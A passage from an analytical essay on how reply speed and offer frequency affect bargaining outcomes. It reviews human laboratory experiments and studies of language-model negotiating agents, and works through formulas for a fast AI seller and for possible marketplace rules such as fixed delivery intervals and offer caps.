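In theory, the size of the cost difference doesn't matter either. Zwick and Chen (1999) tested this in bargaining over 50 Hong Kong dollars. Each refusal cost one player between $0.50 and $5 and the other between $10 and $14.50, and theory predicted that the low-cost player would get at least 90% in every case. But people did respond to the size of the costs. High-cost players sometimes refused an offer and then proposed a deal that left them with less than the offer would have. They did this more often when refusing cost them little and the other player a lot, and less often as they gained experience. Zwick and Mak conclude that people demand less fairness when it costs them more. If so, people might be less resistant to an AI that loses only a tenth of a penny per round, because refusing its offers costs it almost nothing.

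### Fast offers, slow payment

In a real negotiation, slow talks also delay the money. Kim and colleagues ran an experiment that delayed the money without slowing the talks. They had 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargain by computer over 500 tokens worth $50. Each student played ten games, and the computer drew one of them for payment. All the offers were made within a session of about an hour and a half, but each refusal postponed one person's payment by a week and the other's by a month. Each refusal also had a 25% chance of ending the talks.

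In theory, this is also a test of unequal reply times, because the equilibrium is the same as if one person took a week to make a counteroffer and the other took a month. The students may not have seen it that way, since the wait affected their payment and not the conversation.

About half of all opening proposals were equal splits, but students with weekly delays asked for significantly more than those with monthly delays, mainly because fewer of them proposed an equal split. With a discount rate of 10% a year, theory predicts only a small difference, with opening demands of 289 tokens for weekly delays and 284 for monthly ones, because the 25% risk matters much more than a few weeks' interest.

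The advantage disappeared when Kim and colleagues added a week's wait to every payment, including payments for immediate agreements. If people discounted at a constant rate, the extra week shouldn't matter. In a third treatment, each refusal delayed both students' payments by a week, but only one student could be paid on the day, and that student did worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that people put special weight on immediate money and exploit the same tendency in others. A house sale takes weeks to complete, so differences in patience may matter less there than they did for students who could leave with the money.

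An earlier experiment by Manzini (2001) found no effect of patience. She told each player how much their partner would pay to avoid a month's delay, but opening offers were not significantly correlated with these amounts. Even players who agreed immediately were not paid until the next day, which fits the finding that patience matters mainly when someone can be paid at once.

Students received 25 to 40 tokens more when they opened than when they responded. With a 25% risk of breakdown and no other discounting, the predicted difference is

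500 × (1 − 0.75) / (1 + 0.75) = 71 tokens,

and impatience would only increase it. The right to propose first was therefore worth about a third to a half of what theory predicts.

We can use the same figures to roughly estimate how often people refuse unequal offers. Students refused about a quarter of all opening proposals, but only between 2% and 8% of equal splits. If half the proposals were equal, they must have refused about 45% of the others. Yet more than 95% of proposers asked for between 250 and 310 tokens, which left the responder at least 190. A responder who refused 190 tokens hoping for an equal split could expect at most 0.75 × 250, or 187.5, and so would lose a little by refusing unless they hoped to get more than half on their own turn.

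### Offers that can only improve

Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, studied what they call the reverse ultimatum game, in which only one side makes offers and can make as many as it likes. The proposer divides 25 tokens, worth five cents each, and every offer must give each side at least one token. If the responder refuses, the proposer may either make a higher offer or end the game with nothing for either side.

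The responder accepts an offer of 24 because the proposer can't go any higher, so refusing would leave the responder with nothing. The responder can safely refuse any lower offer, because the proposer would then get nothing by stopping but would eventually get at least one token by raising the offer. In equilibrium, the proposer therefore ends up with a single token despite making all the offers. A seller who makes all the offers in the ordinary game gets everything because that seller can repeat a price after a refusal.

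A deadline reverses the prediction. The proposer can wait until the last second and offer one token, when there is no time left for a better offer. In the experiment, people kept their roles for 25 games and changed partners each time. There were 96 people in the games with one responder. Another 63 played a version with two responders, in which the proposer could give up on the first and turn to the second. The last two columns, calculated from the number of agreements, count a failed game as zero:

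| Condition | Predicted offer | Average accepted offer | Games with a deal | Proposer's earnings per game | Responders' earnings per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One responder, no deadline | 24 | 13.34 | 87% | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| One responder, three minutes | 1 | 11.48 | 80% | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| One responder, one minute | 1 | 10.52 | 78% | 11.3 | 8.2 |
| Two responders, no deadline | 23 | 10.60 | 99% | 14.3 | 10.5 |
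| Two responders, three minutes | 1 | 8.45 | Over 99% | 16.5 | 8.4 |

The deadline moved the split in the predicted direction, but by two or three tokens instead of the predicted 23. Proposers clearly used the deadline. With one minute to bargain, 87.5% of agreements came in the last ten seconds. Proposers gained little from it with a single responder, because more games failed. The one-minute deadline reduced responders' earnings by 3.4 tokens a game and raised proposers' by only 1.1.

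Competition between responders helped proposers more than a deadline did. In theory, adding a second responder makes no difference, but in games without a deadline it lowered the average accepted offer by almost three tokens. In the last five games with two responders and a deadline, the average accepted offer was down to 7.07 tokens.

Without a deadline, proposers did far better than theory predicts because they were willing to walk away. They ended the game in only 4 of the 166 cases where a responder refused 12 tokens, but in 25 of the 128 cases where a responder refused 13. A responder who refused 13 to get 14 could therefore expect about 14 × 0.805, or 11.3, and was better off accepting. People carried out a threat to walk away that is empty in theory. An AI proposer that cared only about money would keep improving its offer, and a responder who knew this could hold out for much more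 than 13.

### Testing the Coase conjecture

Under the Coase conjecture, a seller who can keep cutting the price soon offers what the most reluctant buyer would accept. *An experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2022) used people's own sense of fairness as the private information. One person repeatedly proposed a division of chips until the other accepted. If some responders might refuse anything less than equal money, and waiting costs little, theory predicts an equal division of the money almost immediately.

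An equal split would prove little if the chips were always worth the same to both players, because people often choose equal splits anyway. Fanning and Kloosterman (2017), in *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, describe a second treatment in which a chip was worth three times as much to the proposer. Equal money then means that the responder gets three quarters of the chips. For comparison, they also ran an ultimatum game, in which the proposer can make only one offer. They report that behaviour closely matched the theory. The experiment supports the idea that a proposer who can always make another offer has to satisfy the fairest-minded responder, though people might also choose equal money without any such reasoning.

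Konovalov and Krajbich (2023) tested a more ordinary sale, with valuations they assigned, in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*. A seller with no cost could make two offers to a buyer whose valuation was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and was known only to the buyer. A deal in the second round was worth 20% less to both. The best price is 50 when the seller can make only one offer, and the earlier formula for a limited number of offers gives an opening price of 45 when there are two.

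Average opening prices ranged from 38.9 to 45.6, close to or below the prediction. Buyers refused 68% of first offers. In 37% of those refusals, the price was below the buyer's valuation, so about a quarter of all first offers were profitable ones that the buyer turned down. Theory predicts 30%. When only one more offer is possible, most people can evidently see that a better price may follow. It is less clear whether they would expect price cuts to continue for years, as the lowest prices in the theory require.

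### What a slow refusal reveals

Konovalov and Krajbich ran this game to study how long people took to answer. Psychologists often model a decision as a process in which a person gradually accumulates evidence until one option has enough support. This takes longer when the options are almost equally appealing. A buyer who values the good at 60 should therefore take longer to refuse a price of 40 than a buyer who values it at 35.

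In two experiments, with 90 and 66 participants, buyers took longer to refuse an offer when they would have gained more by accepting it. A seller who sees a slow refusal can infer that the buyer was tempted and make a smaller price cut.

Whether sellers did so depended on whether they noticed the timing. In one experiment, the screen showed how many seconds the buyer had taken, and 57 of 66 participants set higher second prices after slower refusals. In the other, sellers saw in real time when the buyer had decided. Sellers who had this treatment in the first half made no use of the timing, but those who had it in the second half did, after instructions that drew attention to the change. In a separate survey, nearly half of 179 people said they pay attention to timing when they bargain.

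Buyers who knew that the seller could see their response times answered faster. Their response times still reflected how much they stood to gain, partly because this is hard to hide when people make more mistakes if they decide more quickly.

Konovalov and Krajbich calculate that this information would raise a seller's expected profit from 0.225 to 0.3125, on a scale from 0 to 1, if buyers with valuations above the price always answered slowly and those below it always answered quickly. With valuations from £50,000 to £70,000 and the same 20% loss in the second round, the profit would rise from £4,500 to £6,250.

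A human seller has to notice a pause of a few seconds and guess its length, whereas an AI can log every response time to the millisecond. An email that arrives after five hours would be harder to interpret, since the buyer may have been in a meeting. Even so, Konovalov and Krajbich cite eBay data in which sellers took longer to refuse high offers than low ones, so the pattern also appears outside the laboratory.

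Here a slow refusal is evidence that the buyer has much to gain, whereas in Admati and Perry's model a long silence is evidence that the buyer has little to gain. Their buyer chooses to delay for weeks, which costs money, while a hesitation of a few seconds is a free by-product of thinking. An AI that applied the wrong interpretation would raise its price for the buyers who would refuse it.

### Has anyone varied one side's offer rate?

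None of these experiments studies bargaining in which both sides can make offers but one can make more. The closest ones compare a proposer who can make several offers with one who can make only one, and the responder can never make a counteroffer. Gneezy and colleagues mention one by Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky (2001), in which a proposer could repeat or change a demand over several periods before a deadline. When the sum to be divided stayed constant, the extra offers made no big difference to the split. Theory predicts no difference, because the last offer is an ultimatum in both cases.

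The experiments therefore support a limited kind of proposal power, in which proposers get more than responders but usually much less than theory predicts. How much they get may also depend on where the advantage comes from. Zwick and Mak conjecture that people accept advantages that a bargainer brings, such as patience or low costs, and resist those that the rules create, such as the right to make the first or last offer. They compare this to basketball, where people accept a taller team but not a sloping court. An AI's offer rate could be either kind of advantage. People might tolerate an AI that writes faster but object to a website that gives it nine turns for each of theirs.

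It would be easy to test the theory directly by changing the experiment of Kim and colleagues. Leave out the payment delays, keep the 500 tokens and the 25% risk of breakdown after each refusal, and let one person make three offers for each one by the other. The formula for runs of offers then predicts an opening demand of

500 × (1 − 0.75³) / (1 − 0.75⁴) = 423 tokens,

compared with 286 when the two take turns. In a second treatment, the three offers would share a single 25% risk, so that the other person's turn came no later than before. Theory then predicts 286 again. If people asked for more in both treatments, they would be responding to the number of offers and not to the cost of waiting for a turn.

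## What has been observed when AI agents bargain at machine speed?

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which researchers have held since 2010, had programs bargain against the clock long before language models could. In the early editions, two programs had three minutes of real time to take turns making offers, enough for thousands. Many programs used the other side's offers to estimate its preferences. Because the two took strict turns, each made as many offers as the other, and a slow program delayed both. The competition therefore tested how well a program could use a large number of offers, but not what it gained by making more than its opponent.

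Most recent experiments use agents built on large language models, which write their offers as ordinary text and usually exchange only a handful.

### Do agents take the cost of delay into account?

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment, for at most ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. After each round of delay, a deal kept between 40% and 90% of its value for each side, and both agents knew these percentages. Liang and Xu recorded the split, the number of rounds and the total gain.

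These discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design produced. The models' capability, the buyer's demand and who made the first offer together accounted for the other 10%. In laboratory experiments, people dividing a shrinking sum of money responded far less to discount factors.

The agents were worse at avoiding delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. They realised 95% of the possible surplus before discounting but only 66% after it, compared with 96% in equilibrium. They settled sooner when delay cost more, taking 2.63 rounds when the buyer kept 40% of the value with each round of delay and 3.39 when both sides kept 90%.

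Even the mildest of these delays takes away far more value than a delay in the house sale. An owner who discounts at 10% a year takes about a year to lose a tenth of the value, whereas two programs can finish a round in seconds. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an agent would treat an hour's delay that costs 23 pence.

Liang and Xu distinguish the discount factor in an agent's instructions from how much its owner actually loses by waiting. The owner can choose the instructed discount factor freely, so he could tell his AI to bargain as if he lost nothing from delay. In the experiment, though, both agents received the discount factors as facts, whereas a real buyer would have little reason to believe a seller who claimed to be infinitely patient.

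### Why do agents concede?

The cost of delay can't be the only reason. When models bargained against themselves under the same instructions, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

The Qwen models must concede more as sellers than as buyers. Training that makes models agreeable can't explain this alone, because when a model bargains with itself, both sides are equally agreeable and the effect would cancel out. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other companies' models.

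*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found a similar imbalance in a sale where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 left both sides better off. When the parties could exchange only prices, people settled at about $230,000. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, consistently settled at $225,000. This gave the buyer the whole surplus, even though the two sides took turns making offers.

Language models also accepted most offers in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), which compared them with people and with programs that calculate the best offer from probabilities, all in the same trading game. The calculating programs often refused offers. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), summarizing such work, notes that people and language models reached similar total gains, but people conceded less in their proposals and had more of them refused.

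In theory, a fast bargainer has an advantage because it loses almost nothing by refusing an offer. An agent that accepts most offers gives up that advantage, however quickly it could have countered.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that in several studies of the ultimatum game, models refused low offers on grounds of fairness unless they were instructed to act as pure maximisers. An AI seller without such instructions might turn down the £1 that a buyer offers one second before a deadline.

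None of these experiments isolates the effect of training a model to be agreeable, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

### What happens when people face a model?

In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) had 13 language models play Rubinstein's game with each other. They also recruited 3,405 people to play against models in this and two other kinds of game. In the bargaining game, each round of delay reduced the value of each side's share by between 0% and 20%. The models' 33,700 bargaining games contain 92,800 decisions, fewer than three per game, so most must have ended within a few offers.

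People who made the first offer earned 6.6 points more than a reference model in the same role, and more than any other model. People who responded to a model's first offer earned 17.1 points less than the reference model, while all the models were within about four points of each other. Both figures compare people with a model in the same role, so they exclude the usual advantage of making the first offer.

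Shapira and colleagues suggest that people anchor on the first offer, meaning that the first number they see pulls their later judgments towards it. The correlation between the opener's first offer and its final payoff was 0.63 when a model opened against a person and 0.18 when a person opened against a model. Anchoring would produce this difference, but so would people being more willing than models to accept first offers outright, since an accepted first offer is also the final result.

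If people do anchor, an AI that responds instantly has an advantage that Rubinstein's model leaves out, because it can always have an opening price ready before the buyer has thought of one.

However, this explanation fits poorly with another game in the same benchmark, in which the two sides haggle over a price without discounting. People earned less than every model in both roles, and they fell further behind when they made the first offer. An AI seller may simply be better at this game than most of the people it meets. In both games the experimenters fixed who spoke first and the two sides alternated, so the results are not direct evidence about the effect of reply times.

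### The first proposal to arrive

Speed has its clearest effect when several sellers compete for one buyer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft Research in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. The businesses' agents send proposals, and the customer's agent can ask questions and pay. Bansal and colleagues recorded the order in which proposals arrived and which ones won.

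Agents chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each chose it every time in at least one market. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring a contractor. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues put the usual advantage of being first at ten to thirty times.

Being listed first in the search results mattered much less. When choosing among three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked each position about equally often, though the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third-listed contractor two thirds of the time. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page had larger effects, and that the favoured position varied widely between models.

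An agent that takes the first proposal loses nothing if the later ones are no better. Bansal and colleagues conclude that even a superior proposal would lose if it came late, but some of their results suggest that agents do compare proposals. When the market showed each agent the three businesses that suited its customer best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did better than a random choice among all the suitable businesses, though the good shortlist must have helped.

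When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor proposal.

This advantage differs from the one in the bargaining models, where a seller gets a better price by countering faster than the buyer. Here a seller wins the customer by being faster than its rivals. A lead of a millisecond may work as well as a lead of an hour, but an experiment that reports only the order of arrival can't show whether it does.

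An agent that cared only about money would wait if there were even a small chance of a better proposal, because waiting a second on a £20,000 deal costs far less than a penny. The preference for the first proposal must therefore come from how models make choices. Newer models may not share it, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still reports a strong bias towards whatever comes first, and *PriceBench* (2026) draws conclusions about a model's preferences only if the model passes a test for order effects.

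### When thinking uses up the time

A fast computer doesn't guarantee a fast bargainer. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up the time a person would take to speak it, at 150 words a minute. In one condition the agents learned the time limit only at the start, and in the other they also saw the remaining time at every turn. These are the percentages of talks that ended in a deal:

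| Model | Told the limit once | Shown the time left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-5 wrote so much private reasoning before each message that it averaged about 2.5 messages per negotiation. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B had a similar effect. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, reached the most deals. Under a real clock, models that reason longer may make fewer offers.

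GPT-5.1-chat-latest nearly always failed to agree when it was told only the original time limit, even though it averaged 6.7 messages. With a limit of five messages instead, it agreed in 99% of negotiations, so a shortage of messages doesn't explain the failures. It could evidently plan for a last turn set by a message count but not for one set by the clock.

A repeated reminder to act with urgency, without any figure, worked even better than the countdown. Showing the time left hardly changed the total value of the deals, but it raised the odds that an agent would accept a given offer more than sixfold.

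These agents often let the deadline pass without taking an acceptable offer. If an AI seller behaves like this, a buyer who saves her offer for the last second risks losing the house. Sehgal and colleagues didn't test people under the same conditions, so we don't know how much better a human seller would do. Both sides also ran on the same model, so neither was faster.

### Skill without speed

Comparisons between models usually mix speed with skill. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) largely avoids this. The company gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them in a chat channel. The system picked agents at random to act, so a quicker model got no extra turns.

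Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. If the two effects add up, an item sells for about $5 more when Opus sells to Haiku than when Haiku sells to Opus, which is a quarter of the average price of $20.05. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

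People rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05, on a scale where 4 is neutral, so they didn't notice the difference between the models. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the price after Anthropic adjusted for higher asking prices.

Smaller models generally write faster than larger ones, so in a channel where agents could speak whenever they liked, the Haiku agents might have made more offers and reached buyers first. The random order removed that possibility, so we can't tell whether speed would have made up for their weaker bargaining. If faster agents are also less skilled, a comparison in an open market could understate the value of speed.

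### Do agents learn from refusals?

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest models took 3.25 rounds and realised 98.9% of the possible surplus before discounting, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and realised 91.0%. Liang and Xu interpret the extra rounds as capable agents using proposals and refusals to search for a better contract.

That would be a form of learning, but it enlarges the surplus instead of giving one side more of it. It also requires something to discover, such as the right quantity to order. When two parties haggle only over the price of a house, refusing offers cannot lead them to a better contract.

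The number of rounds doesn't explain the difference by itself either. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised 98.7% of the surplus in 2.45 rounds, while GPT-4o-mini realised only 84.6% in 3.40 rounds.

An agent can also use its extra offers only to make concessions. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a Qwen model, acting for a shipper, that made five offers rising from $2,800 to $2,975, and the other side still refused the last one. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, but it resembles Smith and Stacchetti's model, where a party that speaks again has to be more generous.

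*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) finds that beyond a moderate length, each additional turn is associated with a lower chance of agreement. This is probably at least partly because the hardest cases to settle take the most turns, though long talks could also make the agents less willing to compromise.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have let one agent make more offers than the other while holding the model, the instructions and the cost of delay constant. The experiment would be cheap, and it could extend the test suggested above for people by also varying reply times. Two copies of one model could bargain over how to divide $100, while a server delayed their messages so that the model's real speed had no effect. The server would also end the talks at random at a rate of 10% a minute, and both copies would be told this.

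Let one copy, the fast side, always open. The earlier formulas then predict these opening shares for it:

| Version | Predicted share |
|---|---|
| Each side makes one offer at a time and needs a minute to counter | 52.5% |
| The slow side needs three minutes to counter | 78.6% |
| The fast side makes three offers in a row, a minute apart | 78.6% |
| The fast side makes three offers in a row, 20 seconds apart | 52.5% |

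In the last version, the slow side can make its own offer a minute after refusing the first one, and the fast side still needs a minute to counter. A gain in the second version would show that the wait matters even without extra offers. A gain in the fourth would again suggest that the number of offers matters.

The experimenters could test whether the fast side learns from refused offers by giving the slow side a private valuation and deleting those offers from the fast side's record in half of the games. If the fast side earned less in those games, it must have learned something from the refusals in the others. Even with the record, it might earn less than a seller who can make only one offer, because buyers who expect another price cut have a reason to wait.

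The advantage of arriving first needs a separate test. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures a marketing message's influence by the price premium it can offset, and the same method would work for arrival times. One seller's proposal would arrive a second before a rival's cheaper one, and experimenters would increase the rival's discount until the buyer's agent chose the later proposal. Repeating this with gaps of a minute and an hour would show whether a longer lead is worth more.

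People should eventually play the slow side in all of these games. If two copies of a model both accept almost any offer, the fast one never needs to refuse, so the game doesn't test the effect of its speed.

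## What can the slower party or the rule-maker change?

Suppose again that the AI reads and writes instantly, while the buyer takes ten minutes to write a counteroffer and five to read an offer. With equal discount rates, the AI gets two thirds of the surplus and the house sells for £63,333. In equilibrium, the buyer would counter with the same price whatever the AI asked, so she can write her counteroffer the night before the talks. If she then needs only a minute to check and send it, the AI's share falls to 1/(1 + 5), or one sixth, and the price falls to £53,333.

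The AI could respond by adding a new clause to each offer, such as a different moving date, so that her draft no longer fits. If each clause adds five minutes of reading and nine of answering, she again needs ten minutes for each task, and the price rises to £60,000.

She shouldn't speed up her reading as well. If a tool judged the AI's offers for her in six seconds and she still took a minute to reply, the AI would get 1/1.1 (about 91%) of the surplus, and the price would be £68,182. Sellers on eBay already have a tool like this, which lets them set hidden price limits at which the site automatically accepts or declines an offer. In theory, a human seller who used it but still wrote every counteroffer by hand would weaken his position.

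### Sending an agent of her own

If the buyer leaves the bargaining to software, it can read and write offers faster than she would. If the two sides exchange single prices that either can judge instantly, and her agent takes a second to counter while the seller's AI takes a millisecond, she gets 1/1001 of the £20,000 surplus, or £19.98. If her agent also countered in a millisecond, she would get £10,000, but the seller would then gain £9,980 by cutting his AI's reply time to a microsecond.

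To see how much they would spend on this race, let s_A and s_H be the two speeds, each the inverse of a refusal delay. With equal discount rates, the AI's share is s_A / (s_A + s_H). If each unit of speed costs k pounds, the AI's owner chooses s_A to maximise

20,000 · s_A / (s_A + s_H) − k s_A,

which requires 20,000 · s_H / (s_A + s_H)² = k. The buyer has the matching condition, so if both pay the same k, each spends £5,000. The house sells for £60,000, as it would if neither had spent anything, and half the surplus has gone on speed.

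A company that sells a thousand houses can use the same fast system for all of them. If speed costs the company a thousandth as much per house as it costs the buyer, the buyer gets £19.98 before subtracting her costs and 2p afterwards. She would do better to rent an agent from a firm that serves thousands of buyers.

Speed matters less if judging an offer takes time. When each agent needs as long to read an offer as to write one, the delay after either agent refuses is the sum of the two agents' times, so the surplus splits equally however much faster one agent is. Pricing in whole pence also limits the advantage of speed. At a discount rate of 10% a year, every division of the surplus is an equilibrium once both sides can reply within about two and a half minutes. An ordinary agent is therefore fast enough that the AI is no longer guaranteed the £19,124 it could be sure of against a buyer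 who took an hour.

Traders on stock exchanges have a stronger reason to race. When an exchange processes orders one at a time, the first trader to react to public news can take the whole profit, even with a tiny lead. If the exchange collects orders for a short interval and runs a single auction, such a lead hardly matters and traders compete on price. A buyer's agent that deals with several sellers can also collect offers before choosing. In *LLM-X* (2026), a design for an exchange between personal agents, an agent that asks several contractors for offers can take the first valid one, wait for a limited time, or wait for all of them. Waiting for all would remove the reason to be first, provided the agent compared the offers fairly.

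### Competing for the right to propose

The parties can also spend money to get the next turn. In mediation, for example, they may hire experts to persuade the mediator to favor their proposal. In *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition* (Yildirim, 2007), each party can exert effort before every round. In the two-party example, a party's chance of proposing equals its share of the total effort.

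Let p_A and p_H be these chances, and V_A and V_H what the parties expect before they spend anything. Winning the turn raises either party's payoff by the same amount,

S = 1 − δ_A V_A − δ_H V_H.

At the best level of effort, each side spends p_A p_H S, which gives the AI

(1 − δ_A) V_A = p_A S − p_A p_H S = p_A² S.

With equal patience, the AI's share in the frequent-offer limit is therefore p_A² / (p_A² + p_H²).

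If effort costs the AI a ninth of what it costs the buyer, the AI wins the contest to propose nine times out of ten and gets 81/82 of the surplus, or £19,756. It would get £18,000 if the rules gave it nine tenths of the turns. Contests give it more because both sides spend the same amount on each one, and that amount is nine tenths of the buyer's expected winnings but only a tenth of the AI's. The two sides agree in the first round, so hardly any money is wasted when rounds are short. The buyer accepts a low offer to avoid the contests that would follow a refusal.

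The AI gains even more if the highest bidder always gets the turn and the loser has to pay as well. Ali (2015), in *Recognition for sale*, studies this case, which resembles a race that only the faster side can win. Suppose each unit of the bid costs the AI β times what it costs the buyer, with β slightly below 1. Competition takes away everything the buyer could gain. Let W be the AI's expected payoff. A turn is worth 1 − δW to the buyer, so the AI can be sure of winning if it bids that much, and

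W = 1 − β(1 − δW), which gives W = (1 − β) / (1 − βδ).

With a cost advantage of 1% and a discount rate of 10% a week, the AI can expect £200 if there is only one round, £8,319 if rounds are a day apart and £18,887 if they are an hour apart. As the time between rounds approaches zero, the amount it can expect approaches the full sum.

Limited budgets change this result. *Deadline Effects in a Competitive Bargaining Model* (Board and Zwiebel, 2014) gives each party a fixed amount to spend over a fixed number of rounds, with no discounting. The highest bidder in each round makes the offer, and only the winner pays. If each side has £20,000 and there is a single round, both bid the full £20,000 and the winner's payment uses up the surplus. With ten rounds, the opening bid is only £19.55, and each side can expect £9,990. Bids would double after every refusal, so both sides want to save their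 money. A party that wins one auction has less left for the next, and with a suitable rule for ties the two end up taking turns to make offers. In a long game, an extra £100 in the budget is worth about £50. If a rule-maker can't prevent such a contest, equal spending limits would keep the split close to equal.

Yildirim and Ali both assume that the parties behave the same way in every round, at least when the talks have no final round. Without this assumption, the outcome is much less certain. Houba, Li and Wen, in *Bargaining with costly competition for the right to propose*, find many equilibria, including some with late agreements and costly competition.

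### A fixed interval between offers

A website could make the AI's fast replies useless by delivering messages only at fixed intervals τ, alternating between the two sides. Suppose τ is long enough for the buyer to read an offer and write a counteroffer before the next delivery. She finishes reading e_H after a delivery, so refusing delays a deal by τ − e_H. The AI replies to her counteroffer instantly, but she receives the reply only after τ and then has to read it, so its refusal delay is τ + e_H. With equal discount rates, the AI's share is

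(τ − e_H) / (2τ) = 1/2 − e_H / (2τ).

If she needs five minutes to read an offer and ten to write one, the prices are:

| Time between deliveries | Price |
|---|---|
| No rule | £63,333 |
| 15 minutes | £56,667 |
| One hour | £59,167 |
| One day | £59,965 |

A short interval favours the buyer, because the AI gains nothing from writing quickly but still has to wait for her to read. Daily delivery brings the price within £35 of Rubinstein's equal split.

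The stock exchange auctions open both sides' offers at the same moment. The site shouldn't do this, because the parties would then be naming sealed prices, which allow any division of the surplus.

In theory, the parties accept the first offer, so waiting for deliveries costs them nothing. Real bargainers often refuse it, and the language models in Liang and Xu's experiment needed almost three rounds on average. With daily deliveries, two refusals would cost the parties about £11 of the £20,000 surplus at a discount rate of 10% a year, but £563 at 10% a week.

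Today's marketplaces instead set maximum reply times, so a seller's AI can still answer within a second. According to eBay's *Making a Best Offer*, a seller has 24 hours to answer a buyer's offer, and a buyer has 96 hours to answer a counteroffer. If eBay held back each answer until the time limit expired, the AI's refusal delay would be four times the buyer's, and the house would sell for £54,000.

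### Limits on the number of offers

If the buyer has to answer every offer before she can make her own, a cap on the AI's offers per turn limits its share of the offers. As the time between offers approaches zero, the price approaches £65,000 if the AI makes three offers for each of hers, and £60,000 if it makes one.

A cap on the total number of offers has a very different effect, because it creates a last offer. eBay lets buyers make up to three or five offers on most items and ten on most vehicles. When a seller opens with an offer, the buyer can send at most three counteroffers. If the seller can answer the third, that answer is a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the AI seller opens under this rule, every reply takes a day and both sides discount at 10% a year. Working backwards from the AI's final offer shows that the buyer gains only about £16. In practice, she can usually buy from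 someone else, which protects her better than a fourth counteroffer would.

Experiments with software agents can have the same feature. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a buyer agent and a seller agent take turns, and reaching the maximum number of rounds counts as a rejection. In each round, a separate model checks whether the buyer has accepted, so the seller's last price is effectively a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

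A total cap on offers can also help a seller that doesn't know the buyer's valuation. If the AI makes all the offers, one a day, and the buyer's valuation is anywhere between £50,000 and £70,000, it opens at £50,326 when it can continue forever. If the site allows it only three offers, it opens at about £59,995, because the buyer knows that the price cuts will soon end. A cap meant to restrain the seller would therefore commit it to stop cutting its price, which it couldn't do by itself.

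### How long an offer stays open

A site could also require every offer to stay open for at least an hour, so that an AI couldn't withdraw a long contract while the buyer was still reading it. This rule wouldn't change the equilibrium price if both sides know the valuations and there is no deadline, because the AI would repeat the same terms after a refusal.

Requiring offers to stay open for an hour matters more when the buyer's mortgage approval expires at five on Friday, because it stops either side from waiting until the last second to make an offer. The last offers must be made by four. Suppose both sides send theirs at exactly four, £69,999 from the AI and £50,001 from the buyer. Each then has an hour to accept the other's price and hopes the other will accept first. Neither gains from being able to make offers faster, but both may hold out too long and lose the sale. The site would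 also need a rule for what happens if both accept in the last second.

An open offer protects the recipient only if it binds the sender. On eBay, a seller's offer is valid for up to 96 hours, but until the buyer pays, other people can still buy the item and the seller can change their mind. A binding offer would prevent the seller from accepting a better price from someone else in the meantime, so the seller might ask for more to compensate.

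### Offers that must improve

In the tournament described in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, agents could move their offers in only one direction, and an agent that broke this rule forfeited the negotiation. In theory, such a rule can greatly favour the side that receives the offers, as in the reverse ultimatum game.

Suppose the AI makes all the offers in whole pounds, and each price must be at least £1 below the last. By refusing a gain of G, the buyer can get at least G + 1 one interval later. She therefore refuses if δ(G + 1) > G, that is, if

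G < δ / (1 − δ).

The AI knows this and opens with the highest price that she will accept. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this gives:

| Time between the AI's offers | Price |
|---|---|
| One week | £69,479 |
| One day | £66,350 |
| About 4 hours 20 minutes or less | £50,001 |

Under the rule, a fast AI gets only £1 of the surplus, because the buyer loses almost nothing by waiting for the next cut. Without the rule, an AI that made weekly or daily offers would get £70,000.

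The rule works only if a refused offer lapses. If the offer stays open, the AI can in effect repeat its last price by sending nothing. Even if offers lapse, an owner who expects to gain only £1 may not list the house on that site, or may threaten to end the talks, as some proposers did in the experiments.

### Who would agree to a slower pace?

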